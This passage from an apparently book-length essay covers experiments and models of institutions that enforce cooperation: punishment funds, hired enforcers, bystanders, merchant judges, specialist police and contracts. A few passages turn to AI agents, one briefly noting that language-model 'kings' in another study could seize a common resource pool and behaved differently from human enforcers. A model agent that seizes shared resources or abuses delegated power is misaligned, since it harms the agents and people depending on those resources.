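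Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised survival under fatal scarcity to only 15 per cent, even though every proposal to expel an agent then took effect. Starting the community with a treasury of 100 units raised survival to 27.5 per cent, and all five agents remained at the end in ten of the eleven successful runs. By then the lake supplies 7 units a round less than the agents need, so the treasury could cover the shortfall for the whole game, but only if the agents passed a law to share it out.

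## Institutions that take over punishment

Rehm's agents paid nothing for the program that enforced their laws, but people have to pay an enforcer, usually before they know whether anyone will break the rules. Under pool punishment, members pay in advance into a fund that pays for punishing defectors.

Unlike Hobbes's sovereign, such a fund depends on its members' money, and they can stop paying. Members who support it pay the same amount in every round, even if there is nobody to punish, whereas a peer punisher pays only after somebody has defected.

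The advantage of paying in advance is that it shows who supports the institution. When everybody cooperates under peer punishment, nobody can tell members who would punish a defector from second-order free riders, who would leave it to others. Pool punishment makes second-order free riders identifiable because they haven't paid, and the institution can fine them for it.

### Fining members who don't pay

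Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, worked out how much these fines matter. In their main example, five people may each contribute 1 to a joint project. Each contribution is tripled and split among the other four, so if all five contribute, each gains 2. Before contributing, each may also pay 0.7 into a punishment fund, and every free rider then loses 0.7 for each person who paid. Anyone can instead stay out and earn 1.

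The table shows what one person earns if the other four all contribute and pay into the fund.

| | Fund fines free riders only | Fund also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes and pays | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Contributes but doesn't pay | 2 | −0.8 |
| Does neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stays out | 1 | 1 |

If the fund fines only free riders, the best choice is to contribute to the public good and let others pay for the fund. As more people do this, the fines shrink until free riding is again more profitable than contributing. If the fund also fines people who don't pay into it, paying is the best choice and the institution is stable. One payment covers both kinds of fine, so a member cannot fund the fines on free riders and leave the fines on non-payers to others.

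Sigmund and colleagues simulated a population in which people tend to copy whoever earns more and occasionally try something else at random. Without fines for non-payers, people who pay into the fund make up only a seventh of the population in the long run, but with these fines almost everyone pays. When people can also punish each other directly, peer punishers dominate if nobody fines second-order free riders, while people who pay into the fund dominate if somebody does.

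Peer punishment does well in these simulations but repeatedly breaks down. While everyone cooperates, punishers lose nothing and earn the same as second-order free riders, so the number of punishers can fall by chance. A free rider saves 1 by not contributing and loses 0.7 to each punisher in his group, so he gains if there are fewer than two. A fund prevents this, but its members earn 1.3 each instead of 2, which Sigmund and colleagues describe as efficiency being "traded for stability".

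Neither kind of punishment develops in their model unless people can stay out. If everyone is free riding and nobody can leave, a lone member who contributes and pays for punishment loses 1.7, and his fine of 0.7 is too small to make the others contribute. If people can leave, they do, because staying out earns 1 and free riding earns nothing when nobody contributes. Once most have left, two people who start again and both contribute and pay for punishment earn 1.3 each, and others copy them. This works only if people who stay out get no share of what the project produces, so it would not work for the farmers' flood wall.

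In this model anyone can end up in a group with anyone else. Models in which people interact only with their neighbours give conflicting results. *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (2011) reports that some spatial arrangements of strategies keep a fund going even when non-payers are not fined. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) finds that a fund lasts only if non-payers are fined heavily enough to stop them from prevailing.

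### An institution that people can see

Sigmund and colleagues assume that people decide whether to contribute to the project without knowing whether anybody has paid into a punishment fund. Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues (2014) let them find out first in *Sanctions as honest signals*, which makes a new, opportunist strategy possible. Opportunists never pay into the fund, and they contribute to the project only if there is a fund that would fine them for not contributing.

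The amounts are nearly the same as before, except that one payer is enough to set up the institution and the fine is always 1.5. Someone who pays always earns 1.3, because everyone in his group then contributes. An opportunist earns 2 if at least one of the other four has paid, and nothing otherwise. If *x* is the share of opportunists and everyone else pays, he earns 2(1 − *x*<sup>4</sup>) on average. The two strategies do equally well when

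2(1 − *x*<sup>4</sup>) = 1.3,

which gives *x* ≈ 0.77. In equilibrium, then, fewer than a quarter of the people pay for the institution, but 73 per cent of groups have at least one payer and full cooperation.

The average person earns 1.3, exactly as much as when the institution forces everyone to pay. Without forced payment, money is lost in the groups where nobody pays, while forced payment makes each group pay for the same institution five times. If the members of a group instead split a single payment of 0.7 and the institution fines anyone who refuses to pay their share, each earns 1.86.

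Visibility also makes the option to leave the game unnecessary. In a population of free riders, opportunists behave like everyone else, so they can become common by chance. Once they are common, a single payer gets the other four players to contribute and earns 1.3 instead of nothing.

Paying in advance also makes the threat of punishment more credible than it is among peers, because the members have already spent their money. But people have to know that the fund exists, and in one version of the model the institution lasts only if roughly three-quarters of the population do. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that one payer is enough. When Schoenmakers and colleagues made the fine grow with the number of payers, a stable institution could still develop, but only under some combinations of costs and fines.

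All these models leave out institutions that punish cooperators. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) added them, raising the number of strategies to 65. When players could not see which institutions existed, the antisocial ones lowered cooperation by about 6 percentage points, even though few players supported them. When players could see the institutions, the antisocial ones did not undermine cooperation. A minority again paid to punish free riders, most of the others were opportunists, and players who supported an antisocial institution did worse than both groups.

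### Police or private revenge

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, tested the predictions of Sigmund and colleagues on people. In each round, each member of a group of five could take €0.40 and sit out, or play a public goods game and choose whether to contribute €0.50. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and divided them among the players. Before seeing who had contributed, a player could pay €0.50 for "police", which cost every offender €1. Afterwards, the player could also fine individual offenders €1 each, paying €0.50 per fine.

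Eight groups had both options. Only free riders could be fined in the first ten rounds, but in the next 15, contributors who had not punished (second-order free riders) could be fined too. At first people rarely used either option, though they paid for police slightly more often than they punished others themselves, which the model had not predicted. After the change, most members of the group paid for police in 87.5 per cent of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment almost disappeared.

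Police were an expensive solution. Each player earns €1.05 a round if everyone contributes and nobody pays for punishment, but €0.55 if everyone also pays for police, only 15 cents more than by sitting out. In six other groups, which had police but no peer punishment, fining non-payers reduced average earnings by about a third.

The word "prefer" in the title is too strong. The experimenters imposed the fines on non-payers, and once the other four members were paying, anyone who refused saved €0.50 and lost €4, so people may have paid only to avoid the loss. The fines on non-payers also always came after round ten, so some of the change could be due to experience. A later experiment by Christian Hilbe, Traulsen and Röhl (2014) is better evidence of what people want, because its participants voted on the institution. According to *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016),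 participants tended to vote for an institution that also punished members who did not support it.

### The hired gun

An institution can cost less if it punishes fewer people. In *Gun for hire*, Andreoni and Gee (2012) designed one that punishes only the group member who contributes least. They compare it to police who ticket only the fastest car, so a driver can avoid a ticket by being the second fastest.

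In their game, each of four players has five tokens. A token is worth $3 to a player who keeps it and $2 to every member of the group if he contributes it, so by keeping it he gains $1 and the other three lose $6 in total. The hired gun fines the lowest contributor $3 for each token he falls short of the second lowest, plus another $3, so the lowest contributor always ends up $3 behind the second lowest. If all four contribute the same amount, each pays $3 unless they have all contributed everything, in which case nobody pays.

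Suppose everyone contributes three tokens. Any player can escape the $3 fine by contributing a fourth token, which costs him only $1. The others are now in last place and have a reason to catch up with or overtake him. This continues until everyone contributes all five tokens and earns $40. A player who then keeps one token gains $1 but pays a $6 fine, so full contribution is the only equilibrium.

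The fine can be small because it depends on the gap between the two lowest contributors, and players trying not to come last will not leave a large gap. The enforcer needs to know the exact contributions of only those two. The fine for ties is essential because without it, four players who all contributed nothing would face no penalty, and none would gain by contributing more. In *Firing the right bullets*, Liu, Riyanto and Zhang later tested the mechanism with other sizes of both fines.

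Andreoni and Gee's participants were willing to pay for the hired gun more than 70 per cent of the time, and it raised welfare by 15 to 40 per cent, mostly because peer punishment declined. Even when peer punishment was still available, members of groups that had hired the gun largely stopped fining one another. This suggests that many people want free riders punished but don't insist on doing it themselves.

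Inaccurate records would be a serious problem for this rule, because punishment is based on the lowest figure. If everyone contributes everything but the enforcer understates each person's contribution one time in 20, he will fine somebody innocent in about 19 per cent of rounds.

### Giving power to one member

A computer administered the fines in these experiments. Gross and colleagues tested whether a group could turn one of its own members into an enforcer. Their 350 participants played 20 rounds of the familiar public goods game in fixed groups of five. Each player has 20 units, contributions grow by half, and a player gains 14 units by withholding everything.

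A player could assign up to 10 punishment points, each of which cost him 1 unit. The damage each point did depended on his power. Everyone started with a power of 1, so a point took 1 unit from its target, and no player could cancel a free rider's gain of 14 units alone. A player with a power of 3 could do so with five points.

The first round had no punishment, and the second introduced it. From the third round on, the groups differed in how members acquired power:

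- **Fixed power (16 groups).** Everyone kept a power of 1.
- **Voluntary transfer (27 groups).** Before each round, members could give some or all of their power to others, or take it back.
- **Copied transfer (27 groups).** Each group was paired with a voluntary group, and every member's power rose and fell with that of his counterpart there.

In all three conditions, members began by contributing about half their units. Contributions then fell by an estimated 0.28 units a round with fixed power and rose by an estimated 0.18 with voluntary transfer. Power was just as concentrated in the groups with copied transfer as in the voluntary groups, but members had not chosen who held it, and their contributions fell by about 0.06 units a round.

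Gross and colleagues conclude that only voluntary transfer sustained cooperation, because the trend in the copied groups did not differ significantly from the trend with fixed power. But the copied groups' contributions hardly fell, so concentrated power may have helped a little even when nobody had chosen its holder. The evidence on earnings is clearer, since they grew significantly faster with voluntary transfer than in either other condition.

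Members who didn't punish tended to give their power away, and those who contributed or punished free riders tended to receive it. Members contributed more as soon as power became more concentrated, before anyone had used it. They did not punish others for giving power away, though it could look like second-order free riding.

Powerful members earned less than the average because they paid for punishment that helped everybody. Most of Borah's language-model kings behaved very differently, but they could seize the common pool. A powerful member in this experiment could only pay to punish others, and the group could take that power away in the next round. The result shows that some people will do a costly job for their group without pay, but the experiment did not test how they would behave if the job let them steal.

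When members could transfer power voluntarily, cooperation rose in 17 of the 27 groups and fell in the other 10. The two sets of groups began with similar levels of cooperation and transferred similar amounts of power for most of the game. In the successful groups, power usually went to the member who had been most willing to punish free riders. In the others, members spread it among themselves or passed it in circles.

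Even an arbitrary advantage can sometimes be enough. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) describes an experiment in which one of four players could steal half the money of the other three. Any one victim could pay to have all the money returned, and in later rounds the thief then also paid a penalty. In some groups, one victim had to pay slightly less than the others to do this. The table shows how often players stole in the rounds with a penalty.

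| | All victims have the same cost | One victim has a lower cost |
|---|---|---|
| Acting costs a victim less than he recovers | 39% | 21% |
| Acting costs a victim more than he recovers | 63% | 41% |

The players could not talk or vote, but they mostly left the punishing to the victim who could do it at the lowest cost, even when that victim lost money by doing it. They could tell from the costs who should act, and only one person had to. In the game that Gross and colleagues used, the group also had to find a member who was willing to keep punishing.

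### An enforcer chosen by lot

*Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* (Fischer, Grechenig and Meier, 2016) compared peer punishment with a monopoly held by a randomly chosen person. Each group had four contributors and one authority who shared in the public good but could not contribute to it. Either the contributors could punish one another or only the authority could punish them. The total cost of punishment was the same in both cases.

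The 48 groups played 30 rounds. In some groups, everyone saw accurate records of the contributions. In others, each record was correct 75 or 50 per cent of the time and otherwise showed a random wrong amount.

The monopoly ended perverse punishment, the punishment of people who appeared to have contributed more than the group's average. Peers often punished such people, even when the records were accurate, but the authorities did not. Fischer and colleagues suggest that an authority has less reason to resent generous people, because she cannot contribute and so does not look stingy beside them. Contributors also could not punish her back, so there were no feuds.

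Yet the monopoly did not increase cooperation. With accurate records, and with records that were right half the time, the monopoly and peer punishment did not differ significantly in contributions, punishment or efficiency. With records that were right 75 per cent of the time, contributions in the second half of the game were higher under peer punishment, but the peers had punished one another heavily in the early rounds, and the two systems did not differ significantly in efficiency.

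This result warrants caution for two reasons. With accurate records, most people contributed close to the maximum under both systems, which left little room for improvement. The experiment also had only eight groups in each condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Still, other experiments with randomly chosen punishers found similar results. Fischer and colleagues cite two in which groups contributed more when everyone could punish, and a third that found no difference in cooperation. With a single enforcer, group members cannot feud by punishing each other back and forth, but if the enforcer is unwilling to spend money on punishment, nobody can replace him.

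### Does it matter who chose the enforcer?

In an experiment in Uganda, Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman (2011) had some groups elect a monitor, a member who could punish the others, and chose the monitor by lot in other groups. According to Fischer and colleagues, elected and random monitors punished very similarly, but people cooperated more under elected ones. If so, stricter punishment by elected monitors cannot explain the difference. People may have thought elected monitors had more right to punish them, which is what legitimacy means here.

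Legitimacy would also explain why a random authority did not improve on peer punishment in Fischer and colleagues' experiment. *Strike one hundred to educate one* cites a meta-analysis in which decentralised punishment was more effective than centralised, but adds that an elected authority's sanctions work better than those of peers. But Fischer and colleagues did not test an elected authority, so their results cannot show whether an election would have helped.

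The results of Gross and colleagues have a simpler explanation. In the copied groups, a person received power because of what his counterpart in another group had done, so power often went to someone unsuited to the job. Members of the ten voluntary groups that failed had chosen whom to empower, but free choice was not enough if they chose someone who did not punish free riders. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to give the same suitable person power by vote in some groups and by lot in others.

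Relying on consent can also fail, because free riders may not want any enforcement. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) grouped people by how cooperative they had been in an earlier game. When the experimenters imposed rules with high penalties, even the least cooperative groups generally obeyed and contributed a lot. When those groups could vote on the rules, they did not develop an institution that achieved this.

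How an enforcer is paid may matter as much as who chose him. *Punishment* describes an experiment in Liberia by Beekman and colleagues, in which punishment by leaders increased cooperation only if the leaders received a flat fee, not if they profited from the punishment. An enforcer on a flat fee may do little, but he has no reason to invent offences. People may also be more willing to obey someone who does not gain by finding them guilty.

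### Institutions for AI agents

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 position paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, applies these ideas to AI agents that share tools, computing power or other limited resources. It argues that researchers should test models together with the institution they work under, because agents that are individually well aligned can still harm one another or the people they serve. Under its proposal, agents need to understand why they are being punished, and penalties need to be proportionate and reversible.

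Rehm's fishing communities provide some support for the first claim. The agents were reluctant to expel members, as most people would probably want AI agents to be, yet nearly every community failed under fatal scarcity. A shared treasury saved some communities without changing the agents' values.

The position paper adds no evidence about which institutions work. On its poster, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues present a research agenda and describe their experiments as ongoing. Existing experiments with language models do not test the central problem of pool punishment, which is getting members to fund it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, like Rehm, supplied the enforcer themselves, so the agents could not cut off its funding. In the experiments where models chose between groups with and without sanctions, the models had tokens set aside for punishment and punished one another directly.

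A direct test would let agents spend their own earnings on an enforcer, with and without fines for those who refuse. It should also vary whether agents can see that the enforcer has been paid. Language models that maximise their own points might behave like the opportunists in the model by Schoenmakers and colleagues, and contribute only when they know someone has paid the enforcer. But a population of only opportunists would have no enforcer, so at least a few agents would have to be willing to pay for one.

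## Judges, bystanders and specialised enforcers

Group members who punish one another, or elect a member to do it, have a stake in the dilemma they police. A third party is not a player and gains nothing by ruling for one side or the other. This is why Hobbes wanted third parties to settle disputes, but it also leaves them with no obvious reason to spend time or money on other people's quarrels.

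A third party need not do everything that enforcement requires. Suppose a merchant delivers wool three weeks late and the buyer demands compensation. Three jobs follow:

- **Finding the facts.** Somebody has to establish when the wool arrived and what the two had agreed.
- **Declaring what counts as a violation.** Somebody has to decide whether three weeks is too late.
- **Applying force.** If the merchant refuses to pay what he owes, somebody has to make him pay or make him regret refusing.

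Hobbes's sovereign finds the facts, assigns fault and punishes. A judge without police can only find the facts and declare a merchant at fault, then hope that the merchant's other customers will shun him.

### Bystanders who pay to punish

In *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004), Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested whether uninvolved people would pay to punish others. In one experiment, two players each had 10 points, which they could keep or send to the other player. The experimenters tripled any points sent, so this was a prisoner's dilemma in which greed and fear were both 10. An observer with 40 points then decided how much to spend on punishing each player. Each point she spent took 3 points from her target. Everyone was anonymous and played only once, so she could not profit by punishing.

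| What the player did | Observers who punished | Player's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on a cooperator | 45.8% | 10.1 |
| Defected on a defector | 20.8% | 1.8 |
| Cooperated with a defector | 8.3% | 0.2 |
| Cooperated with a cooperator | 4.2% | 0.3 |

On average, the observers' fines almost exactly cancelled greed but barely reduced fear, so a player who expected his partner to defect still did much better by defecting. Envy cannot explain all of this punishment, because a fifth of observers punished players who had both defected, even though those players ended up with 25 points each and the observer had 40.

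In another experiment, participants could punish either their own partner or a player from a different pair. Fehr and Fischbacher arranged the pairs so that no two players could agree to punish each other's partners. When their own partner defected, 67 per cent of participants punished him, and he lost an average of 25 points. When a stranger defected on a cooperator, 59 per cent punished him, but he lost only 9. Bystanders were almost as likely to punish as the people directly affected, but they spent much less. Since defecting gained a player 10 points, punishment by one bystander was not quite enough to deter it.

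Two bystanders would be enough if each punished as heavily as one does alone, but people may free-ride by leaving the punishment to others. In a later experiment in India and the United Kingdom, British observers punished defectors less often and less heavily when other observers were present. When the observers could also punish one another for doing nothing, they punished defectors more, and mutual cooperation became a Nash equilibrium.

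Other experiments suggest that third parties punish partly out of concern for their reputation. Robert Kurzban, Peter DeScioli and Erin O'Brien (2007) found that third parties punished more when their choices were not anonymous, even if only the experimenter would know what they chose. Fehr and Fischbacher's observers also had to say in advance how they would respond to every possible outcome, and people may overestimate how angry they would be. When Eric Pedersen, Kurzban and Michael McCullough (2013) avoided this and other possible distortions, victims punished unfair treatment but witnesses did not.

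A group that relies on bystanders therefore needs to give them some reason to act and to tell them what happened. In the experiments, the researchers provided that information.

### A judge without police

In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how merchants in medieval Europe could trust strangers. A merchant who sold bad cloth at a fair might be far away before the buyer noticed, and no state could reach him there. In their account, merchants developed their own commercial code, the law merchant. Judges applied it but had little power to make a distant merchant pay.

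In their model, two traders who deal honestly each earn 1, and two who cheat each earn 0. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. If all traders knew how the others had behaved, they would not need a judge, because a cheater's next partner could punish him by cheating him, even if she was not his victim. With α = 2 and β = 1, this threat keeps everyone honest if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2.

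In a large community, however, traders don't know how strangers have behaved. Milgrom and colleagues take the extreme case in which no two traders ever meet twice and each knows only about his own trades. Cheating then has no later consequences, so everybody cheats. They add a judge who keeps records, and each trade now has six steps:

1. Each trader may pay *Q* to ask the judge whether his partner has any unpaid judgments.
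2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader who consulted the judge beforehand may appeal to him afterwards, at a cost of *C*.
4. The judge investigates, without ever making a mistake. If an honest trader has been cheated, the judge awards him *J*.
5. The cheat either pays, which costs him *f*(*J*), or refuses, which costs him nothing for now. Moving wealth is expensive, so *f*(*J*) may be greater than *J*.
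6. The judge records any unpaid judgment permanently.

Traders deal honestly only if both have consulted the judge and neither has an unpaid judgment. For this to be an equilibrium, the award must meet three conditions. It must cost a cheat at least α − 1, or he would gain by cheating and then paying. It must be at least *C*, or his victim would not bother to appeal. And the cheat must prefer paying to losing all his future trade, which is worth 1 − *Q* in every later round. Together, these conditions require

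δ(1 − *Q*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ max[α − 1, *f*(*C*)].

Suppose that consulting the judge and appealing each cost 0.5, that α is 2, and that half of any wealth a trader hands over is lost in the transfer. An award of 0.5 then just covers the victim's appeal and costs the cheat 1, which cancels his gain. The cheat will pay if δ is at least 2/3.

Very large fines would make the system fail, because the judge cannot make a trader pay more than his future business is worth to him. If δ is 0.8, the cheat will refuse any award that costs him more than 2. His victim, expecting to receive nothing, will not appeal, so the judge will never hear about the offence.

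Each trader would also like to avoid paying the fee of *Q*, since checking a partner's record mainly protects other people by making a bad record a disadvantage. The model solves this problem by denying an appeal to anyone who has not paid, so his partner can safely cheat him and does so. This judge only has to refuse to help people who don't pay, whereas a punishment fund has to fine members who don't contribute.

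When the system works, nobody cheats or appeals, so the traders pay only to check records. In the example, these checks still take half their profit. A state that can seize a cheat's property could save them this expense, although they would have to pay taxes for its courts and officers. Milgrom and colleagues therefore suggest that merchants could already enforce contracts without the state, and that the state made enforcement cheaper.

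### A judge who demands bribes

Because traders fear a bad record, the person who keeps the records could extort them. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who demands a bribe from an honest trader and threatens to report an unpaid judgment against him if he refuses.

In their equilibrium, each trader expects that if he pays once, the judge will demand everything he can earn in every later round. Someone who pays therefore has no future profits to protect. He cheats his current partner, ignores the judgment against him, and makes α − *Q*, less the bribe. Someone who refuses misses one round of trade but earns 1 − *Q* in every round after that. Even a tiny bribe is not worth paying if

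δ(1 − *Q*)/(1 − δ) ≥ α − *Q*.

With the same numbers as before, δ must be at least 3/4 instead of 2/3. The judge then gains nothing from his threat, because the trader stays away and the judge loses his fee. This holds even if the trader can't tell anyone else what the judge did.

It does not protect the system from a trader who really has an unpaid judgment. He would pay the judge to hide it, because a clean record would let him cheat someone else. The trader and the judge would both profit, as when an enforcer sells permission to defect. Milgrom and colleagues think this is probably the hardest kind of dishonesty to deter, and their model does not deal with it.

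Milgrom and colleagues' history is also in dispute. Their main example is the Champagne fairs, the centre of international trade in Europe in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (2012), find that public institutions enforced contracts there. Milgrom and colleagues themselves note that the fairs controlled who came and went, and imprisoned merchants caught cheating there. The fairs therefore cannot show that a bad record was enough to keep merchants honest without force.

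### Agreeing on what is wrong

The traders in this model agree on what counts as cheating. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) consider buyers who disagree. One buyer might regard late delivery as a breach of contract, while another might not mind it but insist on particular packaging. Neither can easily predict what the other will consider a breach.

A central institution can settle which conduct is wrongful by publishing a way of classifying it. Hadfield and Weingast call this a common logic, which can come from sources such as village elders, a merchants' guild or the United States Supreme Court. In their model, the institution has no power to punish anyone, and buyers punish a seller's wrongful conduct by refusing to buy.

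Suppose two buyers each pay a seller 10 in advance for goods worth 15 to them. Delivering the right goods costs the seller 6, so he can save 6 by cheating one buyer. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing one sale in the next round costs him 3.6 in today's terms, and losing both costs him 7.2. Only a joint boycott deters him, so each buyer must be willing to boycott him for cheating the other.

The arrangement begins when one buyer boycotts the seller for two rounds and names the code he has broken. If the other buyer joins her in the second round, the seller expects them to act together in future and stops breaking the code. From then on, if one buyer ignored a violation, the other would conclude that the code no longer suited the first and would give up on it too. Each buyer therefore has a selfish reason to punish wrongs done to the other.

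Suppose that the seller has an opportunity to cheat each buyer a fifth of the time. An unprotected buyer makes 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2 a round on average. If the code forbids a fraction *r* of the deliveries that she would consider wrongful, it adds 3*r* to that average. The second buyer gives up one round of trade to join the boycott, which is worthwhile if *r* is at least 0.07. The first gives up two rounds and can't be sure that anyone will follow her. If she thinks there is an even chance that someone will, boycotting is worthwhile only if *r* is at least 0.31.

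A code can therefore win support even if it fits each buyer's ideas rather badly. But the first buyer must choose a code that the second will also accept, and Hadfield and Weingast use this requirement to explain several features that people associate with the rule of law. The code has to be general, because nobody will boycott to uphold rules that protect only someone else. It has to be stable, because buyers give up trade now for protection later. The seller needs much less stability, since he only has to know the current rules when he makes each delivery.

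Clarity matters because, if the code is vague, a buyer can't tell whether another buyer who skips a boycott has abandoned the code or honestly thinks the seller did nothing wrong. Someone must have the last word on what the code means, which may be why most legal systems have a single highest court. That person should also be neutral and willing to hear both sides, or buyers will doubt that the code will protect them when they need it. Hadfield and Weingast argue informally for neutrality and open hearings and don't derive them from the equations.

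This reasoning guarantees fair treatment only to people whose help the others need. If two rich buyers can deter the seller alone, their code need not cover wrongs against a poor buyer. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge this with the example of an elite and a peasant.

The model also makes the buyers' task easier than usual by assuming that everyone sees what the seller did, that consulting the code is free, and that no buyer threatens a boycott to extort concessions from an honest seller. A real institution of this kind would often have to establish the facts too, as the merchants' judge did.

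### When specialists should do all the punishing

Boycotts make ordinary people give up profitable trade. A group can instead assign punishment to specialists, such as police officers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation* (2020), worked out when a group should rely on specialists alone and when its other members should punish as well.

In their basic model, everyone sees what everyone else does. Producers exert effort that benefits the whole group, including a specialist who produces nothing. If a producer shirks, the specialist gives up some of his own payoff to punish him once, and cooperation continues. If the specialist fails to punish him, the producers stop cooperating for good. The specialist punishes because he depends on the producers' cooperation, even though he is not a player in their dilemma.

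Adding a second punishment can weaken deterrence. Suppose that, after someone shirks, the other producers also work less for a round. This lowers the offender's payoff by 3, and the specialist's by 3 as well, since he shares in what they produce. Keeping cooperation going is now worth 3 less to the specialist, so he is willing to spend 3 less on punishment. If each unit he spends takes 2 from the offender, the offender escapes a loss of 6 and suffers a loss of 3, so deterrence becomes weaker. If each unit takes only 0.5, the offender escapes a loss of 1.5 and suffers a loss of 3, so deterrence becomes stronger.

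The result depends on *g*′(*y*), the harm that one more unit of a specialist's spending does to an offender when the specialist is already spending *y*. If *g*′(*y*) is always at least 1, specialists should do all the punishing. If it is below 1 even at the smaller amount a specialist would spend when the others withdraw all their effort, the others should do so for a round while the offender keeps working. Between these cases, the others should withdraw just enough effort to bring *g*′(*y*) to 1.

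The specialist should also punish each offence only once. If he kept punishing someone for the same offence, that person would have less reason to start working again.

### Is a specialist worth a lost worker?

A group that appoints a specialist enforcer loses a producer. Suppose that a producer who exerts effort *x* benefits each of the *k* other members by √*x*. Without a specialist, the producers can deter shirking only by threatening to stop working. A shirker would save *x* in every round but lose *k*√*x* per round from the next round on, so the highest effort they can sustain satisfies *x* = δ*k*√*x*.

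A specialist who fails to punish saves money only once but loses *k*√*x* in every later round. He will therefore spend up to δ*k*√*x*/(1 − δ) on punishing a shirker. If each unit he spends costs the shirker one unit, this is also the highest effort he can enforce. The table shows the results for a discount factor of δ = 0.2.

| | Group of 5 | Group of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort without a specialist | 0.64 | 16 |
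| Effort with a specialist | 1 | 25 |
| Group's total payoff without a specialist | 12.8 | 1,344 |
| Group's total payoff with a specialist | 12 | 1,500 |

Adding a specialist makes everyone else work harder in both groups, but only the larger group gains enough to make up for the lost worker. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find more generally that specialists can support more cooperation when groups are large, people are patient or punishment is effective. But more cooperation does not always raise the total payoff. If the discount factor in the larger group rises to 0.4, the producers come so close to the best level of effort by themselves that a specialist lowers the total payoff slightly, from 2,016 to 2,000.

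Specialists have another advantage in large groups, where someone soon shirks by accident and sets off a grim trigger. With a specialist, cooperation collapses only if a producer shirks and the specialist then fails to punish him. If the specialist accidentally fails to punish one lapse in a hundred, a lapse starts a collapse one time in a hundred instead of every time.

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, specialists do their duty because the producers would otherwise stop cooperating, so no further enforcers are needed to police them. But this threat is extreme, and once a specialist has failed in his duty, the producers would all be better off replacing him and continuing to cooperate. A specialist who expects them to do so has less to fear. The basic model also leaves out specialists who use their power to rob the producers.

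Producers can punish more precisely if they can exclude an offender while still cooperating with everyone else. The specialist enforcer then loses little, so he remains willing to punish. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that, where specialists need the community's help, excluding the offender works better than having everyone work less. Exclusion requires a benefit that the group can withhold from one person, which it can't do with the protection of a flood wall.

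People also need to know whom to exclude. In a small village they may see an offence for themselves, but in a city they may learn about it only because the police have made an arrest. The police help the community to punish by finding the facts, even if their own penalty is light. If they also arrest innocent people who refuse to pay bribes, neighbours can learn much less from an arrest about whom to exclude.

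## Mediators and binding contracts

A specialist enforcer punishes people whether or not they agreed to it, but mediators and contracts bind only the players who choose to use them. A mediator makes a player's move for him according to a published plan, and a contract makes players pay one another according to what each does. Either can bring about cooperation between strangers who meet only once, as long as somebody outside the game makes the mediator or contract work.

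### Letting a mediator play

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, each player may delegate his move to a mediator. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for him.

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Cooperate | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

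If the other player delegates, delegating yields 3, defecting 1 and cooperating 0. If the other player doesn't delegate, delegating does as well as defecting and better than cooperating. A player therefore never does worse by delegating, and if both delegate, they cooperate. The plan removes fear, because a delegator can't be left cooperating alone, and greed, because anyone who tries to exploit a delegator meets defection.

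The mediator collects no fines and needs to know only who has delegated. But it must control the delegators' moves and keep to its plan. A player who bribed it to cooperate on his partner's behalf could defect and get 4 instead of 3, so he would pay a bribe of up to 1.

A larger group has to decide how many members must delegate before the mediator cooperates. In the five-player public goods game, suppose the mediator contributes everything for the delegators only if all five delegate. Each then gets 30, and anyone who withdraws gets 20, so nobody wants to withdraw, but one stubborn or careless member can stop the scheme. If four delegators are enough, the scheme can go ahead without the fifth member, who gets 44 while the delegators get 24 each. Everyone would rather be the one who stays out, as in other voluntary schemes.

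### Paying one another

Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which a player who defects pays the other 2. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| With the contract | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating yields 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 2 instead of 1 against a defector, so it is dominant. Any payment above 1 would achieve this. The payment reduces greed and fear as much as a fine of the same size, but the money stays with the players.

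Binding contracts still need a court, because a player who has defected holds 4 and would rather keep it than pay. Somebody must be able to establish that he defected and collect the money. If each player deposits 2 beforehand, nobody has to collect from a defector afterwards, but both have to trust whoever holds the deposits. Money also can't make up for every loss. Tewolde and colleagues point out that someone attached to an object may not be able to pass on its value by giving it away.

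### Promises that nobody has to accept

This contract binds the players only if both sign it. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, studied what happens if each player instead makes binding promises alone before the game. They found that the outcome is not always efficient, even if the players know everything about the game and contracts cost nothing. According to Tewolde and colleagues, such promises do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

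An example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is 5 instead of 4, so that greed is 2 and fear is 1. Ann promises to pay Bob 2.5 if she defects and he cooperates, and Bob makes the same promise to her. If both promises stand, both players cooperate and each get 3.

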